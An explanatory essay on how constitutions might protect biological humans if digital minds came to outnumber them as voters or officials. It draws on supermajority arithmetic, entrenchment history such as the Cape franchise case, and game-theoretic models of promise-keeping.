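# Constitutional Protection of Biological Humans Under a Digital Majority

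## Why might biological humans need constitutional protection from a digital majority?

A constitution can protect a minority by putting certain rights beyond the reach of an ordinary vote. Under a digital majority, the minority would be biological humans, meaning humans living in organic bodies, and most voters, legislators, judges, police and soldiers would be minds that run on computers. No country is in this position, and some of the scenario's premises may never come true. But constitutional protections work only if someone enforces them, and it is unclear who would do so once humans were outnumbered and lacked the force to compel it.

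A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Engineers might design one from scratch as an AI system, or copy the structure of a particular human brain closely enough that the copy works as the brain does. Such a copy is called an upload, or whole brain emulation. A digital person is a digital mind that has, or is assumed to have, the moral or legal standing of a person.

### Copying, speed and designed goals

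Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. A digital population could therefore change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. A human takes nine months to be born and many more years to grow up, while a copied mind starts as an adult. If firms keep making digital minds until a worker's wage only just covers the cost of running one, wages could also fall below what a human needs to stay alive. Humans would then live on property or public support, both of which depend on law.

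Digital minds could also think much faster than people. Because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, Shulman and Bostrom infer that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a digital legislator could do nearly three years of thinking in a day. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares a much milder imbalance, in which technology moves ten times faster but people do not, to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections, court terms and committee stages run on human timetables and would lag in the same way.

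Parents cannot choose their children's politics, but the designer of a digital mind might be able to choose its preferences outright, however arbitrary. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that copying an AI with suitable goals produces a whole population that wants the same thing. They conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Democracies have long experience with immigration and new generations of voters, but none with a large, unanimous voting bloc created only a week earlier.

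### Outvoted, or merely outgunned

"Digital majority" covers two situations that call for different remedies. In the first, a digital electorate, digital minds are citizens and outvote humans. This might happen because a legislature gave AI systems the vote, or without any such decision if human citizens uploaded themselves, kept their citizenship and multiplied.

If digital minds staff the courts, the police and the army, humans could hold every vote and win every election, yet find that nobody carries out the results. To reduce this danger, Bostrom and Shulman propose that societies build autonomous AI security and military forces only under the joint control of several groups, with active measures against coups.

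The officials case depends on much weaker assumptions about the future than the electorate case does, because a machine can hold an office without being conscious or a citizen. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience (the capacity to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view) to work as a judge, while most of the researchers did not.

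In the electorate case, the majority could harm humans through lawful votes, so humans would need rules that limit what it may do. In the officials case, the law may already protect humans, but they have no one to apply it.

### Why ordinary stability might not be enough

Human minorities have sometimes lived safely for long periods under majorities that could have crushed them, but Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to think that such a record would not be good enough under a digital majority. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property continued at their historical intervals, but measured in the faster time of digital minds, a person living a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausibly large number of upheavals. They conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

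A simple hypothetical model shows how strong the argument is if its premise holds. If a society has one serious upheaval every *T* years of its own experience, and its members think *s* times faster than humans, a human who lives *L* years will live through *n* = *sL*/*T* upheavals. If each upheaval has an independent chance *p* of stripping humans of their protections, the chance that a human keeps them for life is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

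If political upheavals come every 50 years and each carries a 1% risk, a person who lives 80 years meets 1.6 of them on average and has about a 98% chance of getting through them safely. If society runs a thousand times faster, the same person meets 1,600 upheavals, about one every 18 days, and the chance drops to roughly one in ten million. For a 90% chance, the risk from each upheaval would have to be no more than about one in 15,000. Hardly any political institution has a record long enough to show that its risk is that low.

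The argument's weak point is its premise that political upheavals would speed up as much as thought does. Plotting, bargaining and quarrelling between digital factions might well speed up, but armies would still have to move and power stations would still take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* stresses that acceleration would be uneven. The historical rate of upheaval also may not carry over. Bostrom and Shulman think that advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, partly through "treaty bots", machines built to enforce agreements, though they offer all their propositions tentatively. But the argument does not need a thousandfold speedup. If politics ran only ten times faster, the same 1% risk would leave the person with about an 85% chance of keeping their protections for life, which is a poor guarantee against being killed or starved.

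### What experts expect, and what they dispute

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about these issues in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. Their definition of a digital mind, a computer system capable of subjective experience, is narrower than the one above. They also told participants to count only digital minds whose capacity to be benefited or harmed, which they call welfare capacity, is at least roughly that of a human.

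| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Chance that anyone ever creates them | 73% |
| Chance that they exist by 2030 | 20% |
| Chance that they exist by 2040 | 40% |
| Chance that they exist by 2050 | 50% |
| Chance that they exist by 2100 | 65% |
| Time from the first one until their total welfare capacity equals that of a million humans | 2 years |
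| The same, for a billion humans | 5 years |
| The same, for a trillion humans | 10 years |
| Share of human citizens who would favour basic protection from harm for them | 50% |
| Share who would favour civil rights as well | 30% |

The answers on growth and rights assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. The answers on rights concern the situation ten years after that date, and only 50 of the 67 respondents answered those questions.

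The growth figures are the most likely to mislead because they measure welfare capacity rather than the number of minds. A small number of minds with enormous capacities could account for much of the total, so an estimate of five years to reach the equivalent of a billion humans does not predict when there will be a billion voters. Respondents' estimates also varied widely. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to reach the billion mark was 89 years.

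Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds likely or important, but the forecasts of timing look fairly robust to that bias. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a larger group of AI researchers, who were not chosen for an interest in the subject. Those researchers gave a median chance of 70% that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100, and the US public gave 60%. Still, this agreement shows only that the guess is common, because nobody has a track record in forecasting the arrival of machine consciousness.

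The survey suggests that a digital electorate is unlikely to emerge soon. Only a tenth of respondents expected most citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds within the decade, and Caviola and Saad's example of a civil right was self-ownership, which falls short of the right to vote. Dreksler and colleagues found that citizenship and voting were among the rights that both of their groups were least willing to grant. If these forecasts are right, a digital electorate would have to emerge later or come from uploads who were already citizens.

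People disagree about whether digital minds would be conscious. In a survey of 1,202 US participants reported in Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*, 45% thought future AI could never be conscious, 23% thought it could, and the rest were unsure. Companies disagree too. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says there is no evidence that AI systems are conscious or deserve rights, while the AI company Anthropic treats whether its own model is conscious as an open question, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Better tests may not end the disagreement. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no experiment can show, without further interpretation, that what it measures is consciousness.

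Whether AI systems should be granted personhood is a separate dispute. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and that even if a system of the present kind were conscious, it would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) respond to a common safety concern by arguing that US law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require a switch that suspends them reversibly.

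Several American states have already legislated against AI personhood. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's legislature had passed one by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient. Such laws are an obstacle to a digital electorate, but they do not obviously stop a government from using AI systems to run a police force.

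Asking whether humans could be safe under a digital majority means assuming, for the sake of argument, that digital minds hold most of the votes or offices. This assumption leaves open whether they would be conscious and whether anyone should make them citizens.

### Locking a rule in place

The state laws on AI personhood are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. In that sense, they do not close the question permanently, despite The Regulatory Review's complaint that they do. They are not entrenched, which would make them harder to change than ordinary law.

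Legal protections can be entrenched formally or politically, but a large enough change in the electorate can defeat both. Suppose a tennis club's written rules allow it to sell its courts only if three-quarters of the members agree. This is formal entrenchment. The club has also let children play free on Saturdays for forty years. The committee could end the custom at its next meeting, but it doesn't try because the parents would vote it out. This is political entrenchment, and it can be the stronger of the two. If a few hundred people join who have no children and want the land sold, they could outvote the existing members and end both protections without breaking a rule. A digital electorate could remove constitutional protections for biological humans in the same way, and much faster if copies of digital minds could vote.

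Constitutions can protect a minority in several ways. A bill of rights lists things that the government may not do to people. An amendment threshold lets a minority block changes to that list while it still has enough votes, and an unamendable clause forbids certain changes altogether. Courts with the power of judicial review can set aside laws that conflict with the constitution. Reserved seats, or a whole reserved chamber, give a group its own representatives whatever its share of the population, and a veto lets those representatives stop a decision. In an autonomous territory, the group's own government makes and enforces most of the law. All these protections depend on officials to count votes honestly, judges to rule against the majority, and police to obey the judges.

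The devices also secure two kinds of rights. Protective rights, such as the rights to life, bodily integrity and subsistence, guard against harm and deprivation. Power-sharing rights give their holders a part in government through seats, vetoes and offices.

A digital majority might be able to honour protective rights with little sacrifice. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a split in which humans get 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that draw far more well-being from each unit. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Because digital minds would create such vast wealth, it might also be over 90% as good for humans as keeping everything themselves. Power allows no similar compromise, because a veto is worth having only if it can stop the majority from doing something it wants to do, which will always give the majority a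 reason to resent it. Yet humans who gave up their share of power in return for an income would depend for life on the majority's willingness to keep paying.

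## How long can a supermajority rule protect a shrinking minority?

The simplest power a constitution can leave to humans is the power to block amendments. If an amendment needs three-quarters of the vote, any group with more than a quarter can block it alone. But this protects humans only while they hold more than a quarter of the vote, and the copying of digital minds could push them below that share within a few years.

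### When humans lose the block

Let *H* be the number of human voters, *D* the number of digital voters and *q* the share of the vote that an amendment needs. In the worst case, every digital voter supports the amendment and every human opposes it. It fails as long as *D*/(*H* + *D*) is less than *q*, which rearranges to

*D* < *Hq*/(1 − *q*).

Under a three-quarters rule, humans can block changes until digital voters outnumber them three to one. If all 8 billion living people had a vote, the limit would be 24 billion digital voters. A digital electorate that started at one million would pass that limit at its 15th doubling, when it would grow from 16.4 billion to 32.8 billion.

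| Share needed to amend | Digital voters needed to overcome 8 billion humans | Doubling that passes this number, starting from one million |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 billion | 13th |
| Two-thirds | 16 billion | 14th |
| Three-quarters | 24 billion | 15th |
| 99% | 792 billion | 20th |
| 99.9% | about 8 trillion | 23rd |

Even a drastic increase in the threshold would protect humans for only a few more doublings of the digital electorate. If that electorate doubled every six months, a three-quarters rule would protect humans for a little over seven years and a 99% rule for just under ten. The 99% rule would also let any 1% of voters stop any change, including one that humans wanted. This makes it more pressing to ask why a minority should be able to prevent amendments at all, a question Holmes (1988) raises about entrenchment in general in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*.

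Under a three-quarters rule, an amendment cannot pass if a quarter of digital voters join humans in opposing it, however many digital voters there are and however few humans are left. Under a 99% rule, 1% would be enough. In the long run, then, a supermajority rule protects humans only if enough digital minds vote with them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to uphold protections for humans. A blocking minority of such minds could stop formal amendments but not win elections.

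Mass-produced voters can dilute the humans' allies as easily as they dilute the humans. High thresholds are hard to meet mainly because large populations disagree, but fresh copies of a single mind are about as similar as voters can get. *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* argues that larger and more frequent amendments become possible when the people who must agree have similar preferences.

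### Votes for copies

Bostrom and Shulman describe a choice between changing one person, one vote and regulating the creation of minds. The law professor Ryan Calo posed a similar choice earlier, in *Robot Rights Rule* (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015). He imagines a sentient machine that claims both a right to reproduce and a right to be represented, and asks which one people would take away, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate".

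Shulman and Bostrom test the fairness of such restrictions by asking whether humans would accept them in the same position. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably limit how many each person could have. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most clones. Similar limits on digital minds might then be acceptable.

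One suggestion is that whoever makes a copy should share a vote with it. Under a strict version, an original and all its copies would have one vote between them, however many copies there were. This would work well for uploads. If all of the roughly 60 million people who die each year uploaded at death, and the living population stayed at 8 billion, digital votes would take about 400 years to reach 24 billion.

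The rule works much worse for minds that engineers design from scratch. A company could alter each one slightly and claim that each starts a new lineage. Copies might also merge with one another or with other systems. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can merge in this way. One person, one vote depends on officials being able to count persons.

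Whether the rule is fair depends on what voting is for, a question the philosopher Jeff Sebo raises in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A thousand minds that reason identically could share one vote with little loss if elections exist to gather different perspectives, but each mind's preference should count if elections exist to add up preferences. The case for separate votes also grows stronger over time, because a copy that has lived separately for thirty years may agree with its original about very little.

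A government could instead cap copying, either with a quota of permits or by requiring anyone who makes a mind to post a bond that covers its needs. A digital electorate of one million would take about a thousand years to reach 24 billion if the cap held growth to 1% a year, and a little over a century at 10%. To enforce the cap, officials would have to know what was running on every computer powerful enough to hold a mind. Bostrom and Shulman accept the need for this monitoring and propose digital inspectors that could search private hardware, report any crime and then discard their memories of everything else. They also suggest that the law might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds created lawfully, which would remove one reason for making them.

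Waiting periods are much weaker. If digital minds had to wait 18 years for the vote, humans would keep their block exactly 18 years longer, because the digital electorate on any day would be the digital population of 18 years before. If the law counted years as the digital mind experienced them, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would qualify in less than a week. The purpose of the wait would also be hard to state. In The Boston Globe's *Robots Need Civil Rights Too* (2017), Calo asks whether a robot with an adult's consciousness from birth would have to wait 35 years to run for US president.

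Requiring separate human consent removes *D* from the calculation, since an amendment would fail unless human voters also approved it in their own vote. Under a similar rule in the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Yet *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that every rule in that document can be amended, and on that view even the Senate guarantee could be removed. Separate consent would also require an official list of humans, and as a group veto it would have the same weaknesses as the vetoes held by reserved chambers.

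All these repairs are themselves only rules, so the constitution would have to entrench them as well.

### Clauses that no majority may change

Some constitutions protect certain principles from amendment, whatever the value of *q*. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 normally allows amendments with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' basic role in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

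India's constitution contains no such clause, but its Supreme Court created an equivalent. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the judges held by seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. Three years later, Parliament rewrote the article on amendments to say that its amending power had no limits and that courts could not review its amendments. The Supreme Court struck down those changes in *Minerva Mills* (1980).

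India's Parliament tried to get around a limit on amendments by amending the amendment rule. The same move is conceivable in Germany, because Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. A majority could try to repeal it and then change whatever it had protected. Most German lawyers think the clause implicitly protects itself, but this interpretation protects the clause only as long as judges accept it.

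A majority can also replace the whole constitution. Germany's Basic Law provides for this in Article 146, which says that the Basic Law expires when a new constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force. If most of the German people were digital, they could write the new constitution, though lawyers dispute how far Article 79(3) would limit its contents.

Other countries have replaced constitutions without such an invitation. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert recounts in The Sun's *Made to Be Broken* that the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote in 1669 to be unamendable, did not last. The first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to any amendment, but the drafters of 1787 provided that their new constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. *The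 Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes two recent cases. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past hostile legislatures, so they oversaw the replacement of their countries' constitutions in 1993 and 1999. Both new constitutions extended the president's term.

### The Cape franchise, 1951–57

A government can also keep the threshold and change who votes on the amendment. South Africa's government did this in the 1950s to remove voters of mixed ancestry, officially classified as Coloured, from the common electoral roll in the Cape.

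When the Union of South Africa was formed in 1910, the Cape allowed men of any race to vote if they met certain qualifications, while the rest of the country restricted the vote almost entirely to white men. Under the South Africa Act, a British statute that served as the new country's constitution, Parliament could remove Cape voters because of their race only if two-thirds of all members of both houses, sitting together, agreed. Another section required the same majority to repeal this rule, so Parliament could not first remove it by an ordinary vote.

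The supermajority rule stopped protecting Black African voters once enough members of Parliament turned against them. In 1936, a joint sitting removed them from the common roll by 169 votes to 11.

Coloured voters in the Cape were still on the common roll when the National Party came to power in 1948. The new government lacked a two-thirds majority in Parliament, and in 1951 it passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act by ordinary majorities in each house. The Act moved these voters to a separate roll, on which they could elect four white representatives. The government argued that Parliament had been free to ignore the two-thirds requirement since 1931, when Britain recognised the full legislative independence of its dominions.

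Several Coloured voters sued, and in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952) the Appellate Division, the country's highest court, unanimously ruled in their favour. The judges held that Parliament was sovereign but could legislate on this subject only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. Parliament responded with the High Court of Parliament Act, which made its members a court with power to overturn judgments that struck down Acts, and they promptly overturned this one. In a second *Harris* case later that year, the Appellate Division unanimously held that the new body was Parliament under another name, not a court.

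The government won a larger majority in 1953 but still failed to get two-thirds at joint sittings. In 1955, it changed the court and the Senate instead. One law required eleven judges, rather than the usual five, to hear any challenge to an Act of Parliament, and the government appointed the extra judges. Another enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89 and changed how they were chosen, which gave the National Party 77 seats. Neither law changed the franchise, so both needed only ordinary majorities.

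The new senators gave the government its two-thirds majority. In 1956, a joint sitting revalidated the 1951 law and repealed the entrenchment of the franchise. In *Collins v Minister of the Interior*, reported in 1957, ten of the eleven judges upheld the result. Oliver Schreiner dissented because he thought a Senate built to produce a two-thirds majority did not count as a house of Parliament for this purpose. Parliament abolished the four separate seats in 1968.

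The drafters of the South Africa Act had entrenched the right to vote and the two-thirds rule, but not the size of the Senate or the court. A constitution meant to protect humans would need to entrench the citizenship law, the number of legislators and judges, and how they are chosen, because a digital majority could change any of these to gain the votes it lacked. South Africa is only one case, and its Parliament was unusually free to redesign its own upper house. But the Cape's voters had advantages that humans might lack. The courts twice ruled for them, and the government cared enough about legality to spend five years finding a lawful way to win.

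### How long constitutions last

Elkins and colleagues tried to identify every constitution that independent states had adopted since 1789, and found 792. By 2006, states had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of all constitutions last more than nineteen years.

Constitutions lasted an average of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, according to the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007). The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada lasted an average of 43 years, still only about half a human lifetime.

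Replacing a constitution does not necessarily remove every right in it. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between texts before and after amendment. Much therefore survives a replacement, but far less than survives an amendment, and a right that the new majority resents is an obvious candidate for removal.

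Elkins and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that humans should seek the highest possible threshold. In their model, a leader who finds the constitution inconvenient can obey it, amend it or get rid of it. The leader has reason to obey if others are likely to enforce the limits. If enforcement is weak, an easy amendment procedure lets the leader stay within the constitution, while a hard one makes replacement more attractive. Consistent with this, constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer in their data. Norway's constitution is more than two hundred years old, and The Local reports that Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easily Norwegians can change it.

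An easy amendment rule would leave humans unable to block changes, but a very hard one gives a digital majority a reason to discard the whole constitution. Under a 99% rule, a digital electorate with 98% of the vote could not fix even an uncontroversial defect if the humans refused. A sensible compromise would be to entrench a short list of human protections, together with the rules on citizenship and offices that support them, and leave everything else easy to change. Germany does something similar, and it has amended the rest of its Basic Law more than sixty times. But this compromise weakens the majority's reason to discard the constitution only if what the majority wants to change is not on the list.

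It is also unclear how much the formal rule matters. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton found that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. They measured this culture by how often the country amended its previous constitution.

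The measure is crude. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that it makes American amendment culture look rigid because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. Countries also often keep an old amendment rule in a new constitution, so the earlier rate of amendment may partly reflect the rule itself. Still, if attitudes matter even half as much as Ginsburg and Melton think, the record of existing thresholds is a poor guide to how well they would hold with a digital electorate, because they have held among people who grew up with them, and newly created voters would have whatever attitudes their designers had given them.

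All these lifespans could be much shorter in calendar time if digital minds run faster than human ones. If constitutions failed at the same rate per year of subjective experience, minds running at a thousand times human speed would go through nineteen years in about a week of calendar time, and Jones's 43 years in about sixteen days.

Constitutional turnover, like upheaval in general, might not speed up as much as thought does. Elkins and colleagues link the end of constitutions to events such as lost wars, regime changes, the merger or break-up of states, and the arrival of new leaders. About half of all replacement constitutions came into force within three years of a regime change. Digital leaders who did not age might hand over power less often than human leaders, even in calendar time. Fast minds could also negotiate and pass amendments quickly, which might save a constitution that slower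 politicians would have abandoned.

But one cause of constitutional death would probably speed up. Elkins and colleagues argue that a rigid constitution can serve a society well while technology and circumstances change slowly, but serves it badly once they change fast. A digital society could outgrow its constitution in far less than nineteen years, and the provisions that humans had made hardest to amend would be unable to adapt.

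## Why would a digital majority obey a guarantee it could ignore?

James Madison, the chief architect of the US Constitution, did not at first think it needed a bill of rights. In October 1788 he told Thomas Jefferson that majorities in every American state had repeatedly violated such lists of rights, which he called "parchment barriers". He thought a list could help against rulers who betrayed the public, because people could use it to judge when to rise against them. But he thought it could do little against a majority, because no other force in the community was strong enough to make the majority keep its word.

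*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) asks why powerful majorities obey constitutions. The usual answer, that courts enforce them, doesn't explain why people with soldiers listen to judges, who have none. They don't always listen. When the Federalist Party lost the election of 1800 and tried to hold on to power through judges it had appointed, Jefferson's party repealed the Federalists' judiciary law, began impeaching their judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission.

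Elections, federalism and the separation of powers raise the same difficulty, since a majority that could abolish a right could also abolish the institution that protects it. Levinson points out that defining an institution as an arrangement that lasts, as social scientists often do, does not explain why it lasts.

Madison also assumed that the same people held the votes and the physical force. That would no longer be true if digital officials served a human electorate. Rights would then lose even the modest use Madison saw for them, because the human majority could recognise a violation but would lack the force to rise up against it.

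### What makes a constitution stick

Levinson draws on political science to list several ways a rule can become hard to change, even for powerful people who dislike it. Some would still work for a minority with no economic or military power, but most would not.

The most basic reason is coordination. Drivers keep to the right because everyone else does, and people put up with a constitution they would not have chosen because fighting over a new one would be worse. A digital society would need common rules on elections, property and contracts as much as a human one does, so coordination would help to preserve its constitution as a whole. It would do less to preserve the clauses protecting humans, because the majority could delete them and leave everything else in place.

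Agreeing on new rules might also become easier. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They expect AI to reduce the effort needed to check facts, monitor compliance and commit to contracts, which they count in favour of markets. But if digital factions could bargain so easily, they could also rewrite a constitution without the long and dangerous confusion that deters human societies from trying.

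Coordination might help protect humans if the guarantee required almost no sacrifice from the digital majority. American politicians and judges follow the constitutional text most literally where little is at stake, as with the minimum age for a president, and use interpretation to avoid it where the stakes are high. Like the age rule, the guarantee might survive because nobody would think it worth contesting.

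Reciprocity would help humans much less. Democrats in power may leave Republicans free to criticise them because they want the same freedom when Republicans take over. Humans facing a growing digital majority would never get another turn in power, so they could not offer the same restraint in return. Political parties may also support courts as insurance against losing office, but those courts would help humans only if digital parties expected to lose office to one another.

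People also defend rules they have built their livelihoods around. American mortgage lenders support tax relief for homeowners, and traders in carbon permits would support a permit market whether or not they cared about the climate. Digital trustees, lawyers and doctors who made their living serving humans would have a similar reason to keep humans alive and solvent. This could work even if humans had no power, as long as they remained customers. If humans held 0.01% of all resources, the industries that served them would be tiny, but Levinson notes that small, concentrated interests often outlast the broad movements that defeat them.

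Rules can create their own supporters too. A group that has the vote will not vote to lose it, which is one reason extensions of the franchise tend to last. Under a digital majority, this effect would work against humans. Levinson cites a theory that James Michael Curley, a four-term mayor of Boston, and Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe, used hostile rhetoric and harsh redistribution to drive out groups that opposed them, and so shaped electorates that would keep them in office. Digital politicians could have more supporters made without having to drive anybody out.

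Habit might protect humans for a while, because people come to see old arrangements as natural and stop thinking about alternatives. Uploads could keep such habits from their human lives, but minds designed from scratch might have none. In a fast-thinking society, habits could also wear off well within a human lifetime.

Levinson also suggests why procedures might outlast particular policies. He imagines a university department split into hostile camps that still defers to its appointments committee, because each camp loses some decisions but expects to win others, and nobody can predict them all. A rule against killing anyone without a trial might last for a partly similar reason, since any digital mind might one day face an accusation. Digital minds would have less reason to keep a pension for people with organic bodies, because they would know they could never collect it. Humans would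 therefore do better to rely on general rules wherever they can, and to ask for special ones only where their bodies require it.

None of this would be easy to verify in advance. Laws against murder have lasted for centuries, but Levinson would not call them entrenched, because almost nobody has wanted to repeal them. A guarantee for humans might last a century for the same reason, and its record would then not show whether it would hold once the majority wanted the humans' land.

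### When would anyone else resist?

If humans cannot defend themselves, they need others to do it. The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can seize wealth from either. Each group then decides whether to acquiesce or resist, and resisting brings losses of its own. If both resist, the ruler loses power. If only one does, the seizure succeeds and that group bears those losses for nothing. The ruler can therefore rob one group for as long as the other acquiesces, and may share the takings with the second group to keep it from resisting.

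Both groups would be safer if each resisted any attack on the other. To do this, they must agree on which acts to resist, and each must trust the other to do so. Weingast argues that a constitution helps by specifying these acts in advance. His main example is England in the 1680s. The crown stripped its Whig opponents of local power, and the Tories, who supported the king, went along with it. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties joined to remove him. The Bill of Rights that followed listed acts that both parties would resist.

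Suppose a ruler faces two digital factions and a human population too weak to affect the outcome. The two factions could still bring the ruler down together, so humans could be protected despite their weakness. In Weingast's model, groups that interact repeatedly have a reason to defend each other because each may need the other's help later. But humans could not offer such help, so a digital faction would need some other reason to treat an attack on them as a threat to its own safety.

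One such reason is fear of being next. Let *v* be what a faction would lose if the ruler attacked it, and *r* the increase in the chance of such an attack if the ruler gets away with robbing humans. Let *m* be the chance that enough others join the resistance for it to succeed, and *c* the cost of resisting. In this simplified version, the faction gains by resisting only if

*mrv* > *c*.

If a faction has 100 to lose, would lose 2 by resisting, and has an even chance that enough others will join, then *r* must be more than four percentage points for resistance to be worthwhile. The value of *r* depends on what digital minds infer from the attack. Many will wonder when their own turn will come if the ruler seizes the property of everyone who consumes more than they produce, but *r* could be close to zero if the ruler seizes only the property of organic beings.

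The value of *m* depends partly on what each faction expects the others to do. Factions with identical fears might all resist or all stand aside, and a clear constitutional line could determine which. But the model applies only if the attacker needs somebody's support. If almost the whole digital population wanted to rob the humans, no faction would be left to resist.

### What would breaking the promise cost?

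Game theory gives a more exact condition for when a majority would keep a promise that nobody can force it to keep. Let *G* be the one-off gain from breaking the guarantee, and let *L* now stand for the loss that the majority suffers in every later period as a result, perhaps because others stop trusting it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, measure the majority's patience. A loss one period away counts δ times as much as the same loss today, a loss two periods away counts δ² times as much, and so on. The future losses add up to δ*L* + δ²*L* + δ³*L* + …, which equals δ*L*/(1 − δ). The majority therefore has no reason to break the guarantee if

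*G* ≤ δ*L*/(1 − δ).

Suppose the majority could gain 100 by seizing the minority's property. If the minority pays taxes, serves in the army and can take its business elsewhere, the majority might lose 10 a year afterwards. If the minority can do none of these things, the loss might be only 0.1 a year.

| Patience per year (δ) | Total cost of losing 10 a year | Total cost of losing 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
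| 0.6 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 1.9 |
| 0.999 | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| 0.9999 | 99,990 | 999.9 |

At a patience of 0.95, the majority would spare the useful minority and rob the useless one. Very long-lived minds might be more patient. Goldstein and Salib argue that a being that expects to live for millennia has selfish reasons to care about the distant future. No amount of patience is enough if *L* is zero. Enough patience can make up for a small *L*, although in this example even 0.999 is slightly too low.

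But the condition may overstate how much patience helps, because it treats the gain as one-time. Seized land and income would keep producing gains year after year. If the gain is *g* in every period, starting at once, the majority complies only if *g* ≤ δ*L*. Greater patience then increases the value of what is seized as well as the loss from broken trust. When δ is close to 1, compliance depends on whether the yearly loss is greater than the yearly gain.

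The outlook for humans is better if they have only a small share of resources. If they had 0.01% of all resources, the majority would gain only that much by taking everything from them. The majority could lose more than that if the breach made digital factions even slightly less willing to trade with or trust one another. So *L* can be very small and still protect humans, as long as it is larger than what they have.

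Fast thinking could make digital minds less patient in calendar time. Suppose a mind discounts the future by 5% for each year of its own experience. At ten times human speed, it would experience ten years in one calendar year, so its δ for a calendar year would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. At a thousand times human speed, it would give next year's losses practically no weight.

How much this matters depends on who imposes the loss. Human customers might take a year to move their business elsewhere, and a very fast mind would hardly care about a loss that far off. Rival digital minds could retaliate within hours. The fast mind would take that threat as seriously as a slow mind takes threats from its peers, because offence and punishment would both happen on its own timescale. So even if humans kept some bargaining power, a digital majority would have much more reason to fear other digital minds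 than to fear humans.

δ also depends on the chance that the relationship will continue. A copy made for one afternoon's work has little future of its own to protect, unless it cares about the mind it was copied from. If the majority expected all humans to die out or upload within a few decades, it would have little reason to maintain a reputation for treating them well.

### Sharing the same law

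The economist Robin Hanson has argued that the law digital minds would need to keep the peace among themselves could also protect humans. His essay *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) advises people to worry less about whether robots will share their values and more about whether robots will share their law. If humans owned property and made contracts under the same law, robbing them would weaken the institutions that protect digital minds from each other. Hanson makes the argument again in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of uploads, where he compares humans to today's retirees, whose savings workers could take by force but rarely try to.

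The comparison works best if digital minds also become obsolete. A mind designed this year might be less productive than one designed next year. A rule that let the productive rob the unproductive would then eventually threaten nearly everyone, which would raise both *r* and *L*.

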